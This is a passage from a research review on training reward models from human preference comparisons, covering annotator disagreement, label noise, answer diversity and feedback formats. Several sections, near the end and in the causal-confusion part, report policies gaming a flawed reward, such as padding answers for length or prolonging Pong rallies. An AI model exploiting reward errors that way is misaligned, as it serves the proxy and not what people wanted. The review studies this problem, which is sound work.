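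The advantage depended on the training algorithm and the reward model. The robot averages above come from an algorithm called IQL. With another algorithm, TD3BC, and the same simple reward model, the workers' labels led to an average of 51.9, compared with 74.8 for the program's. With a larger reward model that processes the whole clip, the workers' labels led to a higher average than the program's, 71.8 compared with 63.3.

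The workers also had little room to disagree about goals. They all received the same task description, the same standards of judgement, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers discarded work that matched expert labels too rarely. In a test on left turns in the driving simulator, these steps brought agreement with the experts to 98%. The remaining differences in such data mostly concern how people apply a standard, because the researchers had already chosen the standard.

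### How much damage do reversed labels do?

Random reversal is the simplest way to create conflict. Suppose one clip would normally win a share q of its comparisons with another, and a researcher reverses each label with probability p. The clip keeps (1 − p)q of its wins and gains p(1 − q) from reversed losses, so its new share is

p + (1 − 2p)q.

The clip's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2p. The random error in a measured share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. The next table gives an example with a clip that would win 70% of the time.

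| Labels reversed | Share of wins | Comparisons needed, for close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1× |
| 25% | 60% | About 4× |
| 40% | 54% | About 25× |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 75% | 40% | More data favours the wrong clip |
| 100% | 30% | More data favours the wrong clip |

The multiples are larger when the original choice is clear, because nearly unanimous labels contain little random error to begin with. For a clip that would win 90% of the time, they are about 9 and 68.

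Randomly reversing fewer than half the labels does not change how clips rank by Borda count, because the same increasing formula applies to every clip's average win rate. In theory, then, moderate random reversal increases the amount of data needed but does not change which behaviour ranks highest.

In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Páez Franco (2024) tested the six reversal rates in the table on three tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a rod upright with a single control. In Lunar Lander, it lands a spacecraft with four possible actions, and in Bipedal Walker, it walks by controlling four joints. A program generated the labels from the true reward, with some randomness on close pairs. Páez Franco chose the clips either at random or by active selection, which favours clips on which three reward models disagree most.

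At a 25% reversal rate, only Pendulum with active selection showed no significant performance loss compared with training on unreversed labels (p = 0.476). The loss was significant at p = 0.0001 in the other five combinations of task and selection method, and in all six at every higher rate. In Lunar Lander, active selection did better than random selection when no labels were reversed, with a final reward of −989 compared with −2,210 for random selection. At high reversal rates it did worse, dropping to about −30,000 compared with about −18,000 for random selection.

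The thesis concludes that performance degrades with "even minimal conflicting feedback", but 25% is a high reversal rate. Two annotators who each reverse a clear verdict 25% of the time agree with each other only 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed about that often, which was near the bottom of the range for language data. At 40% reversal, two annotators would agree 52% of the time, less than in any of the preference datasets discussed earlier. Páez Franco describes 40% and 50% as common disagreement rates, but how often two people disagree is not the same as how often each is wrong.

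The experiment also did not test larger numbers of comparisons at each reversal rate, so it can't show whether more data would have made up for the reversed comparisons, as the formula suggests. Limited hardware restricted how many comparisons the program could label. Each setting had only three training runs, and the statistical tests compared rewards from the final 20 episodes. The p-values are therefore good evidence that these agents differed, but weaker evidence about what another three runs would produce.

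Random reversal is a poor model of people with different goals because it spreads conflict evenly over all pairs. Under it, an annotator is as likely to prefer a crash to a safe landing as to prefer a slow landing to a fast one, whereas real groups would probably agree about the crash and split over the speed. If a quarter of annotators wanted the opposite of everyone else on every pair, the pooled win rates would be the same as under 25% random reversal, but collecting four times as much data would only make it more certain that the majority's preferences prevail.

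### More annotators, same number of comparisons

Adding annotators usually adds data too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the annotators themselves. To do so, *PrefMoE* kept the number of comparisons fixed while training reward models on feedback from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators, using the workers' walking-robot labels from Yuan and colleagues.

The strongest single reward model got steadily worse as the number of annotators grew, while a mixture of four specialised models built on the same design barely changed. The two scored almost the same with ten annotators, but with 100 the mixture scored 84.3 and the single model scored 77.4.

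The mixture scores a clip in three steps. A shared network first reads the sequence of situations and actions. Four smaller networks, called experts, then each assign a reward to every moment in the clip. Finally a gate, another small network, looks at the clip as a whole and decides how much weight each expert gets:

reward at time t = g₁ × (expert 1's reward) + … + g₄ × (expert 4's reward),

where the weights g₁ to g₄ add up to one. A penalty during training discourages the gate from relying on one expert. Without it, a single expert took over within 1,000 passes through the data. If the mixture has only one expert, it becomes identical to the single reward model, so the researchers could compare them without changing anything else in the code. Going from one expert to two raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.6, and going to four raised it to 84.3.

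| Tasks | Annotators | Single model | Mixture of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, six datasets | 100 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Large maze | 100 | 36.8 | 44.8 |
| Medium maze | 100 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Robot arm, five tasks (success rate) | 10 | 73.4% | 74.6% |

*PrefMoE* attributes the pattern to the diversity of the annotators' criteria. One expert in the mixture might reward a stable gait while another rewards forward progress, whereas a single model has to compromise. The robot-arm results fit this explanation, since a pool of ten annotators leaves little diversity to exploit, and the mixture won three of those tasks and lost two. The medium maze fits less well. The paper's discussion says the mixture narrowly lost there because annotators had few different routes to judge, but its results table shows the mixture ahead by 4.7 points.

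A more basic difficulty is that the gate takes the clip as input but has no information about the annotator. If two people judge the same pair in opposite ways, the mixture still gives each clip one score, just as a single reward model does. It can apply different criteria to different kinds of movement, but it can't represent a conflict over the same movement. Under the Borda theorem, both designs would produce the same ranking given unlimited data and enough flexibility.

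The mixture might cope better with limited, noisy data. When the researchers reversed a further 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels at random, the single model lost about 6.8 points at each step and the mixture about 3.4. Random reversals contain no viewpoint for an expert to learn, so at least part of the mixture's advantage is unrelated to diverse criteria. Four experts also have more parameters than one, so a single model of the same total size would be a useful comparison. But size alone doesn't obviously explain why the gap was so small with ten annotators.

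The single model's decline also has more than one possible cause. If 2,000 comparisons are shared equally, each of ten people judges 200, but each of 100 people judges only 20. People with less practice may make more mistakes even if they all want the same thing. *PrefMoE* assumes that the larger pools disagreed more and reports no agreement rate for each size, so the experiment shows that pool size can matter, but not why.

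### Several labels for the same pair

A developer can also have several annotators judge the same pair and combine their answers. This cancels out many independent mistakes, but the developer has to pay for several labels per pair.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), in which every member judged every pair. They compared a plain majority vote with a weighted vote that estimates each person's reliability from how their answers vary with everyone else's. The weighted vote made fewer mistakes in about 90% of the crowds. The gain was mostly between zero and four percentage points, and it tended to be larger when some members were much less reliable than others. In nearly every crowd, the weighted vote was also more accurate than the best individual.

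Small gains in label accuracy could still matter, because an agent trained on slightly better labels produces different clips for the next round of feedback. The researchers picked one crowd of 15 in which the weighted vote was about four points more accurate than the majority vote, and trained agents on three tasks. In all three, agents trained on the weighted vote earned more reward than those trained on the majority vote, and in two they came close to agents trained on perfect labels. In a second crowd, picked because the two votes were about equally accurate, the agents differed much less.

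The reported averages leave out the two best and two worst of ten runs, and the first crowd was chosen to favour the weighted vote, so these results show what the method can do under good conditions. The experiment also didn't compare collecting seven labels on one pair with collecting one label on each of seven pairs. Both would cost the same, so that comparison matters more to a developer with a fixed budget.

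In a final experiment, Chhan and colleagues gave the simulated annotators different goals instead of a shared one. A one-legged hopping robot was learning both to move forward quickly and to jump high, and 11 of the 15 annotators rewarded speed while the other four rewarded height. After 25,000 training steps, the annotators' weights in the vote separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero, but after 100,000 steps the groups were indistinguishable.

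Early in training, the robot tended not to jump high in clips where it moved fast, so annotators who valued speed and annotators who valued height picked different clips. Later the robot had learned to do both together, and a clip that was better on one measure was usually better on the other. The two groups then gave the same answers, although their goals had not changed. A pool of annotators can therefore seem to share a goal because of the clips it happens to judge, and high agreement at one stage of training doesn't guarantee agreement at the next.

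The weights near zero also point to a risk in the voting method. The method treats a negatively weighted person's choice as evidence against that choice, which makes sense if the person is reliably wrong. But if they belong to a minority with a different goal, the method uses their honest answers as evidence for the majority's choice. Chhan and colleagues suggest identifying the groups first. With 150 simulated annotators, split 110 to 40, an automatic clustering method found both groups at the earlier stage. Separate votes within each group then matched its true preferences with about 1% error for the minority and none for the majority.

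### Different goals and a shared safety rule

People who want different things may still want to avoid the same things. Drivers have different destinations, but hardly any want to crash. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied whether an agent can learn such a shared rule from people with conflicting goals and then follow it in a new task. The new task's reward covers only the goal, not safety.

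They split each person's reward into two parts:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a).

Here s is the situation, a is the action and z is the person. The first part differs between people. The second part is −K for everyone if the action is unsafe in that situation, and 0 otherwise.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which a single reward model learns the safety rule despite the conflict. Let M be the largest personal reward or penalty possible in one step, and L the number of steps. The personal totals of two runs can differ by at most 2LM. If K is larger than that, a single unsafe step outweighs anything a person could gain elsewhere, so everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. The Borda count preserves unanimous preferences, so with unlimited data the reward model scores every safe run above every unsafe run, however much people disagree about where to go.

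The theorem's condition on the penalty K is hard to meet. In a task called Run, a ball has to roll at a target speed without crossing either of two lines. The personal reward is at most 1 per step and annotators compare clips of 64 steps, so the theorem requires a K above 128. The experiments used a K of 10 because larger penalties stopped agents from exploring. They therefore tested a softer rule than the theorem assumes, under which a simulated annotator would accept one unsafe step in exchange for more than ten points of progress elsewhere in the clip.

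The second theorem explains why a reward model that has learned the rule may still be a poor guide. Suppose there are T possible runs, and one group supplies a share p of the data. Take every pair of runs that people disagree about, count how many other runs the group ranks between the two, and let N be the smallest of these counts. If

p > (T − 1)/(N + T),

the reward model's complete ranking is the same as that group's ranking. With ten possible runs and an N of 4, the group needs just over 64% of the data. If people disagree even about two runs that the group ranks next to each other, N is 0 and the threshold rises to 90%.

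A takeover is certain at this share, but it can happen at a much smaller one. When two groups rank the safe runs in exactly opposite orders, a tighter bound in the paper's appendix gives a threshold of one half. The reward model then combines a safety rule that everyone accepts with a destination that only the larger group wanted.

### Why adding the rewards fails

The obvious way to use such a reward model in a new task is to add it to the new task's reward:

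combined reward = (1 − ω) × new task reward + ω × learned reward.

The developer has to choose ω. A low value makes the agent pursue the new goal and neglect safety, while a high value keeps it safe but also pulls it towards the old majority's goal. Lin and Brown made this conflict worse by giving one goal ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, so that goal accounted for 91% of the data in tasks with two goals and 77% in tasks with four. With ω at 0.9, agents stayed safe but did well only on new tasks that resembled the majority's. With ω at 0.1, they did well on the new tasks but often broke the safety rule.

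### Learning skills and recombining them

Lin and Brown reuse behaviour instead of adding the rewards. They start from sets of 16 comparisons, each set made by one simulated person. A network called an encoder summarises each set in four numbers, which serve as a guess at what that person wanted. A reward model learns to predict the person's choices from the clips and these four numbers.

A policy then takes the four numbers as an input and learns to earn the matching reward. Each setting of the numbers produces a different skill, such as heading for the top left corner while avoiding hazards. A second version trains the skills directly on the comparisons, much as DPO trains language models.

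For a new task, the skills stay fixed and a second policy learns to choose among them. At every step it picks four numbers, and the corresponding skill picks the action. This second policy is trained on the new task's reward, with a small penalty for picking numbers unlike those seen before. It receives no safety signal, but every skill came from people who avoided danger, so a combination of skills should avoid it too.

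This lets the agent do things that no annotator asked for. In one task, the simulated people wanted the agent to reach one of the four corners of a map, but the targets in the new tasks could be anywhere on it. A four-legged robot learned from people who wanted it to move in one of four directions, and the researchers then tested it on 40 directions.

The table gives averages over six environments. A task score of 1 matches an agent trained with the true safety rule, and 0 matches random behaviour. A safety cost of 1 matches an agent that considers only the task.

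| What the agent learned from | Task score | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from safety comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Recombined skills, trained through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Recombined skills, trained directly on comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Recombining skills removed nearly all of the unsafe behaviour but lowered the task score by 7% to 8% compared with an agent that knew the rule. The results varied between environments. In the four-corner task, the first version had a safety cost of 0.17, higher than the 0.10 from adding the rewards.

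In the third row, where the simulated people compared clips on safety alone, adding the learned reward worked better than either version of the more elaborate method. A developer therefore only needs to separate goals from safety after collecting feedback if they asked one question that covered both.

The method's main advantage appeared when the data were unbalanced. When one goal had ten times the data, the average task score fell from 0.94 to 0.92 for the first version and from 0.92 to 0.91 for the second, while safety costs rose from 0.02 to 0.03 and 0.04. For the older approach of adding rewards, averaged over ten values of ω, the task score fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and the safety cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Averaging over ω makes the older approach look worse than it would with a well-chosen value, but choosing ω well requires measuring safety, and the method is meant for cases where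 nobody has explicitly defined safety.

### Would the shared rule survive real annotators?

The simulated people in these tests all judged the same clips, whereas annotators in most real datasets judge different ones. When Lin and Brown gave each simulated person separate clips, the safety cost of the directly trained skills rose from 0.02 to 0.10. The other version's safety cost rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, though it also learned from extra unlabeled recordings.

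The method doesn't require the annotators' identities, but comparisons from the same person must be grouped together. Smaller sets of comparisons made the agents less safe. With only a few comparisons, the encoder tends to capture preferences about particular clips instead of the person's goal. It may then represent the less dangerous of two dangerous clips as something the person wanted.

Randomly reversed labels also damaged safety but had little effect on task scores. Developers would prefer the reverse, since task scores are easier to check than safety. An agent trained on careless feedback could perform well in every test of its abilities and still have lost part of the safety rule.

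Even with perfect labels, an agent that combines safe skills can break some safety rules. Suppose a rule allows one unit of damage per run. One skill does one unit of damage in the first step, and another does one unit in the second. Each skill obeys the rule alone, but an agent that starts with the first and then switches to the other does two units of damage. Holding each skill for longer reduces the problem but makes behaviour less flexible. The method is therefore best suited to rules that forbid an action outright.

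Lin and Brown also tried a small language task, in which an agent chose between two replies about pets. Two simulated users ranked birds, dogs and cats in opposite orders, and one of them supplied 80% of the data, but both rejected replies that contained abuse. The agent then had to follow a new ranking. When trained on the ranking alone, it chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. With recombined preferences, it never did, and its task score was 0.75. An agent that never chooses a harmful reply can't score much higher, because half of the test pairs contained one, and avoiding it matches the new ranking only about half the time.

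This test used one prompt and two artificial users, so it shows only that the method can run on text. Agreement rates for language data give mixed evidence on whether human annotators share a safety rule. Annotators agreed much more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness in *RMB*, but slightly less often about safety than about helpfulness in *Safe RLHF*.

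## Does variety in what annotators are shown help?

Annotators who compare two outputs can only express preferences about the ways those outputs differ. If both outputs suit the same people, everyone else has no way to show what they want, however carefully the developer recruited them. Experiments suggest that more varied outputs improve training, but most of them used labels from a model instead of people.

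### A preference that nobody can express

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose half the annotators want each kind, and the reward model scores replies with a simple formula:

score = a × clarity + b × religious content.

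Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted choice between two replies then depends on

a × (gap in clarity) + b × (gap in religious content).

If both replies are secular, the second gap is zero, and no annotator's choice can change b. Both groups pick the clearer reply, so agreement in the data is high, even though half the annotators would have preferred a reply they never saw.

Mixed pairs can be rare even when the model can write both kinds of reply. If it writes a religious reply 5% of the time, only 9.5% of randomly drawn pairs contain one of each. At 1%, the share falls to about 2%, so a developer who pays for 1,000 comparisons gets only about 20 mixed pairs. Showing people both kinds of reply reveals the conflict but does not resolve it, and adding a candidate can change which answer wins, as in the earlier three-answer example.

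### What 15,000 people chose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, written mostly by researchers at Meta, first tests whether models' answers cover what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to match the national population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each.

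For most prompts, the responses differed along one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. Three of the four responses represented the two ends and the middle of a scale, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

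People's choices varied widely on both scales within every country, but the countries differed little from one another. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models gave answers on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's scores. In Hindi, some models' answers were closer to traditional and survival values.

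The 41% figure exaggerates the mismatch because it excludes all cases where people chose the ordinary Llama response. The researchers left these out because that response usually duplicated one end of a scale. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking, so many people were content with what models already produce.

The exclusion also left only about three choices, by a rough count, to determine a typical American's position on each scale, whereas each model's position is an average over all the relevant prompts. Some of the spread among people is therefore probably due to chance, but chance doesn't explain why the models were all in the same corner.

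For collecting feedback, the contents of each set of four candidate answers matter more. When one model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

### Drawing candidates that differ

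To get a wider range of answers, the researchers had a model write all four at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively-correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind.

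They then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. Using about 5,500 prompts from the PRISM dataset, they built three datasets that differed only in where the candidates came from. GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed a chosen value. It also judged how often the trained model expressed that value more than the original model did. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after DPO, where 50% means training made no difference.

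| Value that the labels favoured | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Contrasting answers from a single model worked better than PRISM's original answers from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was a small model given ten examples in its prompt and no training. The original answers did badly partly because GPT-4o often detected no difference in values between them. The researchers then broke the tie arbitrarily, so those labels carried no information about the value.

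The labelling rule stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates well. But each dataset favoured a single value, so the results show that a model can learn one group's preference from contrasting candidates, not what happens when groups' preferences conflict. The researchers also measured success on the same scales they had used to show that variety was missing, and they acknowledge having less evidence about other kinds of preference.

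In 2025 they used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so outsiders can see where annotators disagree. The typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and annotators gave reasons for 44% of their choices.

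The researchers struggled to recruit a representative pool. People over 55 often needed help with the software by video call, 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and everyone had to know some English. To compensate, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match their countries' populations. All the paper's training tests used GPT-4o's labels, so it does not show that contrasting candidates help a model learn from people's labels.

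### Different models often write the same answer

Using several companies' models may not add much variety, because *Artificial Hivemind* found that their answers are often very similar. The study took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. It then measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

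When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

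Random pairs of answers to different requests had similarity scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but this is a weak comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic whoever writes them. Human answers to the same requests would show how much of the similarity is avoidable.

The same project compared its 25 human ratings per answer with scores from automatic raters, including six leading reward models, and did the same for 500 pairs of answers. The reward models matched the average human rating less well on answers that people disagreed about, and were also worse at distinguishing answers of similar average quality.

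Part of this drop would occur even if the reward models judged all answers equally well. Suppose a reward model's score equals the average human rating plus a random error, and the ratings and errors have the same standard deviation. The correlation between score and rating is then 0.71. If researchers keep only a set of answers whose average ratings have half the original standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the errors are no larger.

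The tests on disputed answers are also less reliable, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary more, and the most disputed 2% comprised only 15 answers. The finding still matters in practice, because a policy that mostly writes similar answers gives the reward model these hard cases to score.

### Reward models that know what the user wants

Reward models may do badly on disputed answers because they have no information about what each person wants. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well reward models do when the prompt makes the preference clear. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 requests, in styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, meant to make that answer the only suitable one. For a request to define armed robbery, a short, formal answer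 went with a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one went with a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

Each prompt also had two paraphrases. The last column of the table shows how often a reward model ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings.

| Reward model | Picked the right answer of two | Picked the right answer of four | Same ranking under every wording |
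|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, ranking all four at once | 70% | 49% | 16% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, grading each answer alone | 58% | 35% | 40% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The first two rows include the highest accuracy that any of the 24 set-ups reached on either task. A general-purpose model almost 30 times larger did no better than the small model trained to score answers, and its rankings were much less stable. Training a separate reward model also helped. One built from Llama-3.1-8B picked the right one of two answers 63% of the time, compared with 55% for a DPO-trained policy from the same family when Zhou and Li used it as a judge.

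Averaging over hidden context can't explain these errors, because the prompts stated the preference. A plausible cause is that most training pairs contain an answer that almost anyone would find better, so reward models learn general quality and give too little weight to what a particular prompt asks for. The benchmark can't confirm this because it did not vary the training data. It covers style but not values, and language models wrote all its prompts and answers. Without a human score on the same test, it is unclear how many of the "right" answers are debatable.

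### What should the candidates differ in?

Two answers can look different without differing in anything the developer wants to teach the model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions on contested topics such as immigration, and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone.

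The researchers therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They measured drift as the change in the average probability that a model's answer supports the position. On immigration, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 when the labels favoured support, compared with 0.02 in their test on UltraFeedback. When the labels favoured opposition, which the starting policy rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

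The wider gap in values didn't help every algorithm. PPO hardly changed the model's position on immigration, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The paper describes the effect of the ordinary data as minimal, but training on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO, produced a drift of 0.27 towards support for climate action.

Variety in response quality also helps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) drew candidate responses from 30 language models and trained a policy on the resulting comparisons. Using only the 15 largest models made the policy substantially worse. Using the five largest and five smallest worked about as well as using all 30, at a lower cost. If every candidate is good, the comparisons contain few clear mistakes for the policy to learn to avoid.

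A developer can also choose prompts on which the candidate answers differ. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranked prompts by how much the predicted preferences between a model's answers varied. Training on the top half worked as well as training on a random half, and often better. A reward model chose the preferred answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's choices on those pairs would be equally informative.

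If all the answers to a prompt are alike, another option is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that this improved reward models most when answers to the same prompt lacked variety. This study also used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. Such a model can score any two answers on one scale, whereas a person may struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

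### More prompts or more answers per prompt?

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more prompts and collecting more answers to each. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared the two on mathematics, using up to 11,000 questions and up to 40 solutions to each. A training set of 55,000 solutions, for example, could contain five solutions to each of 11,000 questions or 40 to each of 1,375. For training sets of the same size, reward models trained on more questions were better at picking good solutions to new problems.

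Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so this result is about covering more kinds of problem. Matters of taste require a compromise between using many prompts and having several people judge each one, because a single comparison per prompt can't show where people disagree. Community Alignment included both prompts that many people judged and prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

The effect of task variety is harder to isolate. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train eight models on five public preference datasets, then ran the models through 14 standard tests. One dataset contained only programming tasks, while the largest, TuluDPO, covered many kinds of task. The researchers also combined selected pairs from all five into a new dataset, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. The table shows results for one Llama model with 8 billion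 parameters.

| Preference data | Average of 14 tests | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| Programming only | 50.2 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 69.1 | 58.7 |

Training on programming alone improved the model's programming but lowered its score on science questions by about ten points. A Qwen model trained on the same data did no worse on science, so narrow data don't always have this effect.

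UltraMix did best on average for all eight models, but variety may not be the reason. Djuhera and colleagues also kept mostly well-written prompts and dropped pairs whose label conflicted with an independent reward model. In four of the original datasets, that reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels.

The way UltraMix was built gives a better clue. A first version, selected for quality regardless of task, gave the Llama model an average of 54.2. Adding 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs raised this to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.0, even though their prompts were of slightly lower quality. Those 3,000 pairs make up less than 2% of the final dataset, so the increase in size probably doesn't explain the last gain. However, the gain might be due to chance, since two training runs on the same data might also differ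 by 0.7 points.

### How a reward model learns an accidental cue

Narrow data can also lead a reward model to learn the wrong reason for people's choices, a problem known as causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right. Agents could learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin. Those agents learned from the game's own reward, but comparisons can mislead a reward model in the same way. Suppose it scores a clip as

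score = a × (gets the coin) + b × (runs to the right).

If every successful run in the data does both and every failed run does neither, the comparisons determine only the sum a + b. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 0 and 2. On a new level with the coin on the left, an agent trained with the first pair of weights gets the coin, while one trained with the second runs away from it. No number of additional comparisons on the old levels would distinguish these pairs, but a few on levels with the coin elsewhere would.

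Length can have the same effect in language data. If thorough answers are always longer, a reward model can't separate thoroughness from length until annotators judge some padded answers and some short but complete ones. Varied data also help isolate what people have in common, as in Lin and Brown's simulations, where goals differed but everyone followed the same safety rule.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, errors in people's stated preferences and missing information about the situation all made reward misidentification worse. Optimising the wrong reward then drove the policy towards behaviour that was unlike anything in the reward model's training data and had high predicted rewards but low true rewards.

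### Why comparisons go out of date

An accidental cue in the reward model does little harm while the policy's outputs resemble those that annotators judged. Suppose a reward model gives two points for each useful fact and, by accident, half a point for every 100 words. If the annotators saw answers of 100 to 300 words, length changes the score by at most one point within that range. But a policy that learns to write 2,000 words gets ten points for length alone, as many as for five useful facts. If annotators compare these long answers with shorter ones, they can reject the padding, and the developer can retrain the reward model on their choices.

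Christiano and colleagues tested training without such updates by collecting all comparisons at the start. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The decline in the quality of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries under heavy optimisation fits the same explanation, since they kept optimising against an early reward model.

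Fresh comparisons cover what the policy does now, but its outputs often become more alike as training proceeds. If the starting policy writes a religious reply 20% of the time, 32% of random pairs contain one religious and one secular reply. If training cuts that rate to 1%, only about 2% of pairs do. Annotators who want religious replies then have little chance to express that preference, even if the developer collects new comparisons every week.

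Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a related effect with multiple-choice survey questions. They chose questions whose majority answers differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the training examples. When models answered without reasoning first, training usually exaggerated the larger group's lead. The effect was weakest when training ended with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The researchers suggest that GRPO has less to learn from when most of the policy's answers are the same, because it learns by comparing them with one another.

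That would also make a biased policy harder to correct. The researchers took Llama models that already favoured one party to different degrees and trained them further on new mixtures of answers. Training them to imitate a roughly balanced mixture removed the bias, however strong it was at the start. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to correct a strong bias. When the training sequence included GRPO, some models did not return to balance with any mixture.

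These experiments used fixed survey answers, so they don't show how quickly options disappear from ordinary conversation. But they suggest that it is risky to wait for the policy to produce a rare answer by itself. A developer can instead add contrasting candidates to each round of comparisons, alongside the policy's current outputs.

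## Does the way of asking change what is learned?

After choosing the annotators and the outputs they will judge, a developer has to decide what to ask and what form the answers should take. These choices can change the labels a great deal. Whether they also change the trained model depends largely on how training uses the labels.

### Choosing, rating and ranking

A pairwise choice is quick, and annotators don't need to agree on what "5 out of 7" means. But it shows only which output they preferred, not whether that output was excellent or just less bad than the other.

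A rating records how good the annotator thinks each output is. Ratings also take fewer judgements, since five answers to a prompt need five ratings but ten pairwise choices to compare every pair. But ratings are coarse, so two answers that both get a 5 look identical in the data, even if the annotator would pick the same one every time.

Annotators can also rank several outputs at once. A ranking carries more information than a single choice but is more work for annotators, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Developers can split the ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's did, or train on all of it with the Plackett–Luce model. This extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in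 that order is

[e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰)] = 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

Feedback formats that feel different to annotators can end up nearly the same in training. In its simulated control tasks, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits ratings directly but turns corrections and demonstrations into comparisons. It treats each demonstration as better than random behaviour, which doesn't show what was good about the demonstration.

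### The same outputs, rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into a winner or a tie for each pair. The table shows how the converted ratings matched the annotators' direct choices in 500 human comparisons.

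| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 41% |
| A winner in one format, a tie in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

The researchers concluded that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time, but most of that disagreement involves ties. It may also have little to do with the format. With half credit given when only one side called a tie, one person's choice agreed with the majority of three others 63% of the time, and ratings agreed with choices at the same rate.

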